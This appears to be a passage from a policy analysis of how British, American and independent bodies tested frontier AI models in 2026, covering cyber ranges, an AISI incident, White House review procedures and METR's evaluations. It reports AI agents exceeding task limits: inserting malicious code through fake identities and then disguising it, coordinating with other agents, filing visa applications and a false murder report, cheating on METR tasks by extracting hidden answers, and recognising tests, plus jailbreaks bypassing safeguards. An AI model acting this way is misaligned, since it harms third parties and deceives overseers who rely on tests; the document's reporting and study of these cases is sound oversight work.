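An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reported that both Astra models had formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

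Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off. An unintended router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services from the start. No security team was watching, so the models did not need to avoid detection. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked the latest software patches.

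Other conditions may have made the task harder. The network lacked the old, neglected systems that real companies accumulate, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the network was probably better protected than many corporate networks, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. The models might also have done better with a larger budget or human guidance.

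The Jakarta Post reported that AISI described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That may be right about what the models can do in general, but it seems too strong for this task, since the router fault gave them a head start. The comparison between models is more convincing because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range, though AISI said the older model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

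OpenAI had already classed both Astra models as critical, the highest risk level for cyber capability in its own framework, and AISI's test results supported that rating. The NCSC also used the results to warn British organisations. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

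Another organisation would find it hard to copy the whole exercise, because it would need a model without its safeguards, people who can build a realistic network, and the NCSC's knowledge of how British networks are usually defended. But AISI didn't have all the skills itself. SpecterOps, an American security company that a developer could also hire, helped to build the range, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture.

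The range also lost much of its value as a hard test the first time AISI used it. The institute warned that models may become too capable for new ranges before it finishes building them. An institute that attracts developers with difficult tests has to keep making new ones, and five months is a long time when a developer can release several models in a year.

### Budgets and who builds the tests

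AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre, CAISI. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference in testing capacity, because AISI also does other work, such as running the Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million with outside partners by February 2026 and was funding 60 research projects. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. CAISI's total is more than 40 evaluations, but several evaluations could cover one model, so the totals don't show which centre does more with its budget.

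Running a test can be cheap compared with building it. At the median prices, the 23 successful Zero Energy runs would have cost about $6,700 in total. The large expense is the months of specialist work needed to build the test, which a small centre may need to get from someone else.

The American centre did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it built with the company Scale AI. Scale announced a research partnership with the centre in February 2025, which produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in autumn 2026. The questions concern ordinary chemistry that could also help someone cause harm. A method for making a useful material may also work for a dangerous one, so a model can't judge a question's risk by whether it sounds suspicious.

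FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate on the dual-use questions, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. Even when models recognised that a question might be dual-use, they usually answered it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but her team did not find that pattern.

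Those results suggest that the models were bad at weighing risk against benefit. They are weaker evidence about whether a novice could make a chemical weapon, because answering questions correctly is very different from getting a reaction to work in a laboratory.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale organised the writing and checking of the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government must analyse the findings and make the policy decisions, but his company could build such tests "over and over again" in any field officials cared about. If so, the centre is hard to replace as the body that chooses the subject and makes the result official, but much easier to replace as a builder of tests. Scale also builds evaluation systems for private companies, so some of the developers whose models it tests may also be its customers.

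Developers must not see the questions in advance, or they could train models to answer them. Fenkell said Scale had kept the data private for this reason. Whoever holds the questions therefore has something developers can't easily get elsewhere, at least until the questions leak or models become good enough to answer them all.

AISI publishes Inspect, a set of tools for running evaluations, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard with sustained government support. This would spread AISI's methods, but it would not force developers to go to AISI for a test, because anyone can download Inspect without dealing with the institute.

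### The incident at AISI

An institute that tests models without safeguards also has to contain them. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run of the evaluation within an hour of the alert.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task and took actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

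In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

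AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not escaped from a closed system. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were also off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agents believe that they could not solve the task without going outside its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. It also could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

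AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most evaluation activity, after working with the NCSC to tighten controls on internet access, monitor evaluations in real time and change how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It described this as the first phase of the work.

During the pause, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI could still run less risky tests, so these models did not necessarily launch untested. But if AISI's most demanding cyber tests had been obligatory, at least some of the launches would probably have been delayed, and there is no public sign that any were.

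The incident may also have given developers a reason to share less. An unprotected model is dangerous if handled carelessly, and a company that wanted to keep such a model in its own buildings could cite the July failure. But AISI found the problem itself, published it and changed its procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic had their own incidents that year, so they were not in a strong position to claim that their systems were safer.

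### What the tests have changed

The best evidence that government tests matter is the repairs that followed them. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were specific and serious, and OpenAI fixed them quickly. OpenAI also changed its biological safeguards after reports from AISI, the British institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment evaluations.

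Safeguards have also become harder to break. AISI's specialists took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British department that runs AISI, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI's feedback may have contributed, but developers were also working on safeguards themselves, and the figure doesn't separate the two effects. AISI could still get round the protections of every system it tested.

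Government tests that stopped a release are much harder to find. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes a test in which publicly available jailbreaks defeated an Anthropic model's safeguards in most cases. With specialist software, the same model could match and sometimes exceed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The testers noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. That comparison is fair to Anthropic, but it also shows how a weakness can become a poor reason to hold back one model when many models share it.

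There is no public case of either government's testers delaying or stopping a release against the developer's wishes. OpenAI did stagger the release of GPT-5.6, but at the White House's request. Testers may have had more effect in private, since a developer could postpone a launch after a worrying result without saying why, and the American centre has stopped publishing its findings. But the public record consists mostly of repairs that developers had their own reasons to make, which are weak evidence of power by Emerson's standard.

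Developers' internal tests have had a larger effect on releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 28 September, AISI published a related finding about GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI had already released. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than previous OpenAI models had.

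The two findings concerned different models, so we can't assume OpenAI would have ignored AISI if the institute had found the same fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to shelve that model or to go ahead with the next one. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results.

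## The White House's control over who tests and in what order

In autumn 2026, AISI had a large budget, experienced staff and working relationships with the main American developers. But for at least part of September and October, an office in Washington seems to have decided whether AISI could test the newest American models before release.

### The dispute over AISI's access

In September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee about the institute's lack of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". De Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He offered this as evidence that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, according to Mint.

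On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Both companies had launched new models two days earlier. In Politico's report, as relayed by ITPro, an unnamed senior US official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

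The evidence for the request is fairly strong, although no American official has publicly confirmed it. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The British government said publicly only that AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies.

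It is less clear whether the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Mint inferred that Anthropic was complying with it, but de Zoete wrote his letter before the request became public, and Anthropic gave a different reason. Both explanations could be true, because the American government helps choose which organisations get early access to some models. If it approved only American ones, Anthropic's list would have excluded AISI.

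AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily contradict the official's claim about "every new frontier model". OpenAI had also submitted Astra for the American review, which chief executive Sam Altman called "productive", according to CBS News. If the American review came first, AISI could have tested the model without breaking any policy.

A tester that goes second may not get to test at all. If a developer sets aside 30 days for testing before a launch and American reviewers use all 30, AISI has no time left unless the developer postpones the launch. A government can therefore exclude another country's testers just by insisting on going first.

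The timing was awkward for Britain because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week, proposing that AISI take a leading role in AI regulation and safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. Britain's AI minister later confirmed publicly that AISI was testing the latest models.

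| Event in 2026 | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|
| AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete, in his letter |
| Anthropic does not give AISI Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete, in his letter |
| The National Cyber Director's office asks for American review first (reported 24 September) | Unnamed American and British officials |
| The administration reverses the request (reported 11 October) | The Telegraph; a British minister confirmed that AISI had access |

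The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The office must have made its request before Politico reported it and may have withdrawn it before the Telegraph's report, so the actual length is uncertain.

The administration did not publicly explain the reversal. British diplomacy may have worked, the developers may have wanted AISI's tests, or officials may have finished the reviews they cared about. Without knowing which, we can't tell how easily the same thing could happen again.

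### The procedure in Executive Order 14409

The request concerned a review that the White House had set up only that summer. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review procedure in four steps.

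First, officials build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The order gives this job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director.

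Second, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. Third, if the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Fourth, the developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners might include a power company or a bank that wants to use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do.

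The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be taking part, at least under the text of the order.

Taking part is voluntary, and under section 3(c) the procedure cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. The order therefore created no new power to stop a release, but section 5 preserves any authority that agencies have under other laws.

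The order doesn't mention CAISI, the American testing centre. It gives the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, only a consulting role, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre could still do some of the work, but the order doesn't entitle it to.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that important developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, and the review could be too short to find the risks. It also warns that if the government collects sensitive details about many models, its own systems become a more attractive target for attackers. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

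The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no expert outside the process could catch a mistake. With the same official setting and applying the standard, it would be hard to tell whether a model fell below the threshold because it is harmless or because the benchmark missed what it can do.

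The order is a little less clear than this objection suggests. The NSA director's "determination" seems to refer to the threshold, which several agencies help develop. The developer then asks "the Federal Government" whether its model qualifies. But the NSA director could easily end up making both decisions. Even if another agency decided whether a model qualifies, no outsider would check that decision.

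The federation wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations. These centres already do classified work. Their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They could probably catch technical errors. But the ones the federation names already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be much less independent of the government than of the developers.

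The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This seems easier to defend than publishing the benchmark, because a company can know why it qualifies for early access without learning which attacks the government can detect.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn the procedure into a framework that developers could use. They met the deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. People familiar with the plans expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already taking place.

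The White House decided not to publish it. A spokesperson said that the administration would not necessarily share details with everyone just because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place.

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four parts of the government on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement later that month, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

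On 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government could withhold the records.

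The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, mostly emails, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government wants to keep these records secret because it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted to the National Cyber Director's office in the White House.

The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the White House was already approving customers while other officials were still writing the rules. This fits the staggered release of GPT-5.6 that month, when OpenAI needed approval for each customer.

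*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents Protect Democracy's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The messages are good evidence that it is choosing customers, at least for early access. They are weaker evidence that it is choosing which companies can release products, because approving early customers is different from approving a public release. We also don't know how many names the office rejected. If it approved every list unchanged, it had much less influence than the procedure suggests.

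Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the NSA's role but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that there isn't much to hide yet, that nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start on models that could help it attack or defend computer systems.

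The public may not need to see the results if testing is meant to provide a head start, but secrecy defeats the purpose if testing is meant to reassure people that someone has checked a model. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* makes this second argument and adds that outsiders may suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails, and would have no way to rule it out.

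De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability for triggering a review. Developers would then know whether a model was likely to need a review, without learning how the government tests it.

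Publishing a threshold would also reduce the White House's discretion. At present, developers left out of the August briefing may not know what they would be agreeing to, and those included can't show the public that officials treated them differently from a rival.

### The order that stopped access to Anthropic's models

The White House's requests are easier to understand given what had happened to Anthropic that summer. The government stopped the company from offering its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. De Mooy describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. Export controls, which limit sending sensitive goods or technology abroad, are legally binding.

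The accounts describe the event differently. On 9 July, the Congressional Research Service wrote of the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, while Homeland Security Newswire refers to export controls on the Fable and Mythos models. The roughly 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 is very probably part of the same event, because the models, legal basis and period all fit. The one-day difference could come from whether people count both the first and last days.

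The ban on foreign users probably led to a shutdown because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when that person is in the United States. A company that can't check the citizenship of all its users would have difficulty obeying such a rule without closing the model to everyone. If the order covered internal use, the rule would also have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

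The shutdown shows that the government could interrupt access to a model even though its testers could not. Executive Order 14409 didn't provide that power, but section 5 left agencies' other legal powers in place. Developers deciding whether to take part in the voluntary review therefore had to consider what the government might do if they refused.

De Mooy thinks that developers were probably complying because they expected to lose more by resisting. The earlier model of what a tester can demand illustrates this with invented figures, in which each day of delay costs a developer $10 million and passing a test is worth $50 million. If refusing the test were certain to bring a 19-day shutdown, the developer would lose $190 million from the delay and forgo the $50 million, so it would accept up to 24 days of testing. If the chance of a shutdown were only 10 percent, it would accept about seven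 days.

A shutdown could cost a company more than a delay of the same length, since customers who already rely on a model may leave for a competitor. However, there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI or Anthropic with export controls when asking the companies to withhold models from AISI. The companies may have complied for other reasons, such as wanting government contracts or agreeing that American systems should be secure first. But they had seen what happened to Anthropic, so officials would have had little need to make a threat.

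Export controls are a clumsy way to manage testing. They can stop foreigners from getting a model, but they don't help anyone learn what it can do. They also affect allies. Because AISI is a foreign organisation, a broad enough control could stop it from testing a model even if the developer and the American testing centre both wanted the test to go ahead.

### The American testing centre

The American centre has less independence than AISI had during the dispute, because its own government controls its leadership, its mission and possibly its publications. The Commerce Department changed the mission in June 2025 when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The new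 priorities were American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI, although the centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national security risks.

The second new name, CAISSI, came from an order of late September 2026 in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, which is confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans. The renaming didn't by itself change what the centre does. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing commercial systems.

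The changes of director were probably more disruptive. After the dismissal in April and the later resignation, the centre had no permanent leader. In November, the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director, according to the Associated Press. Running both organisations leaves less time for each. Developers also had reason to wonder whether a new director would honour the last one's agreements.

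The two former officials who described staff reporting informally to a White House office spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre. If they are right, the centre is formally part of the Commerce Department, but officials outside the department influence its work. Such an informal arrangement is hard for Congress to oversee because there may be no document stating who can give instructions.

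The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. In November, the former officials described the informal reporting as recent, so it probably didn't cause the halt. Nobody has established whether anyone ordered it. The centre was small and had no permanent director, so it might also have published less because it was short of staff.

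The centre continued to publish guidance, joining the NSA and CISA on 16 October in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend limiting an agent's access to the network, planning how to shut it down, and resuming work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. They also advise developers to have independent outside evaluators check their controls.

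On 24 November, the centre published a draft on measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI model than without one. The centre will take public comments until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such work could be influential because developers and private evaluators may adopt the centre's methods even if they never submit a model to it.

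Guidance can't replace published evaluations, though. A reader can learn from the draft how to test a model, but not whether a particular model is dangerous. Published results also put pressure on a developer to fix a problem. If only the developer and a few officials know about it, the developer can delay the fix, and customers can't take precautions.

The argument that the centre would gain money and prominence from being closer to the president is plausible. The centre has a small budget and no formal role in the procedure under Executive Order 14409, while the National Cyber Director's office was able to influence which organisations saw new models. With the president's support, the centre might have more say in those decisions.

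AISI's experience also suggests that a testing body can be useful inside government. AISI is part of a British government department and still publishes its results, including an embarrassing account of its own security failure. But a centre that depends on the president's interest could quickly lose influence when the president turns to something else. It may also be reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses a company the president favours. A larger budget would benefit the public more if the centre could also decide when to publish.

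### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, another body with a say over AI safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a member. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and how developers report security breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

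The Force made its first major demand within a week, announcing on 9 October that developers must report security incidents immediately and repair the harm. Anthropic had told the authorities about several incidents it discovered in late September. In one, its AI agents had submitted visa applications on the State Department's website during testing. In another, a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

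It also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public and everyone affected, and expected the company to compensate those affected. But the statement didn't specify any penalties for reporting late or failing to repair the damage, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

The demand probably did not create a legal duty. A week later, the testing centre, the NSA and CISA asked developers to share details of similar incidents voluntarily, beyond whatever the law already required. On 17 October, Clayton was still considering mandatory reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He presented the Force's work as building on the voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House in September.

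Developers may obey anyway, for the same reasons they complied with earlier requests. Clayton said he had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and stop the problem from happening again. Officials can also investigate companies and restrict their exports, so a developer takes a risk by ignoring a demand even when no law clearly requires it to comply.

Incident reports would give the government a record of what a model has done, so a good reporting system could help officials see what testers had failed to predict before release. The visa applications, for example, took place between May and August, and Anthropic found the incidents only in late September. Such a system would work only if developers noticed their own incidents and reported them honestly, which they have less reason to do if the main result is a public reprimand.

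The Force's creation also leaves it unclear whom a developer should deal with. The testing centre is officially the main point of contact, the NSA director decides the cyber threshold, the National Cyber Director's office has been clearing trusted partners, and the Force demands reports when something goes wrong. The government could extend the Force's work after its 120 days or move it to another body, according to TechRadar. The arrangement may therefore change again in February.

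## Independent evaluators and their dependence on developers for access

METR cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. AISI also needs the developer's consent, but it belongs to a government that could pass a law requiring access. An independent evaluator's only leverage is to offer or withhold something the developer wants.

METR has rarely evaluated models without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023, and the developer took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could evaluate without approval because anyone can download their trained parameters.

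### How an engagement works

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside groups to assess a model before release. Some run their own tests, and others review OpenAI's methods. Specialists in fields such as biology try the model on problems they choose. OpenAI offers all of them money or free use of its models, and says that this compensation never depends on the results.

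Some evaluators, including METR, accept no payment for their evaluations. This protects METR from suspicion that it sold its conclusions. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. METR needs these tokens because a large investigation can use more computing than a nonprofit could easily afford.

Evaluators also sign confidentiality agreements. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, an evaluator may use its own work for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the contract's terms and, for any model OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, the model's outputs and the evaluator's findings. An evaluator that found something alarming would therefore need OpenAI's consent to warn the public before launch, when a warning would be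 most useful.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model that summer, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave it the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, both through an API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR does not list the model's parameters or training data among the things it received.

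OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation before METR could publish it. METR's informal understanding was that the teams would check for confidential material and leave its judgements alone. METR did not change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers this and warned them not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

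An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In its list of results, *Scheming research*, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads "We declined to provide any formal assessment". Apollo gives no reason there. The model had speculated during evaluations about whether it was being tested, which would have made good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic still released Opus 4.6, so the refusal gave customers some information but did not delay the launch.

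### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, explains why access matters. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and alter the model's internals, including its parameters. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and used the system, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

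A black-box test is much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one, because a single success is enough to show the ability exists. If a tester sees no harmful behaviour in 1,000 independent trials, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, a product that handles a million requests a day could still behave harmfully nearly 3,000 times a day. Even this limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested.

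An auditor with white-box access can calculate which small changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing, and can train the model a little further to see whether an ability that seems to be missing can easily be brought out. Knowing what the developer trained the model on also gives the auditor a better idea of where to look for problems.

Casper and colleagues wrote before models commonly recognised that they were being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this awareness weakens evaluations as evidence, because a model may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all speculated in writing about being in a test. Under the current voluntary arrangements, evaluators mostly detect such awareness by reading the chain of thought, if the developer lets them. This method catches only what a model writes down,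 and Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness.

Evaluators also need the resources to make use of their access. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public parameters, OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could retrain it to help with biological or cyber attacks. The experiments needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the large developers have. OpenAI ran them itself and spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The assessors improved the experiments but still relied on OpenAI's results.

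Developers worry that deep access will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through controlled interfaces or on the developer's premises, under legal agreements. The arrangements developers made in 2026 were largely of this kind.

### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but the developer might close the account of a researcher who does so without an agreement, or threaten legal action. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get harmful output, and a researcher's jailbreak can look just like a criminal's.

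In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues borrowed further from software security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws. They want a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and disclosure programmes that legally protect researchers and cover more than conventional security bugs. They also want a shared way to send each report to everyone affected, because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

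The largest grants of access since then have gone to organisations that developers picked. A contract protects METR's staff while they examine OpenAI's models, but it doesn't cover a graduate student who finds a flaw using her own account. She might be the better critic, since she has no special access to lose, but she has only black-box access to models that are already on sale.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of a benchmark

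METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. METR can estimate *h* well only if the model fails at a fair number of long tasks. If the model solves nearly all the tasks, the curve never drops to one half within the range of task lengths, and METR has to extrapolate the horizon.

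GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results with these attempts treated differently.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
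|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

The widest interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the estimates to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

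None of the scoring rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a task it didn't solve. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR fell back on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which led it to believe that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This may well be right, but it relied more on the developer's numbers than it would have with a good measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published about two weeks later, went further and placed Sol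 below High, the level under Critical, a claim METR had not vouched for.

METR also found the cheating partly reassuring. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI caught incidents inside the company and told METR about them, so OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell them apart.

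An evaluator with a trusted measure has something a developer can't produce for itself. When OpenAI described its outside testing of GPT-5, it listed METR's time horizon among the benchmarks. After Sol, METR still evaluated models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but its proposals now concentrate on developers' internal incidents, their monitoring of agents and how much AI speeds up their research. METR has to see much more sensitive material for that work, so developers have more to withhold. But another organisation can copy a benchmark much more easily than it can build a reputation for reading a company's private records and reporting on them honestly.

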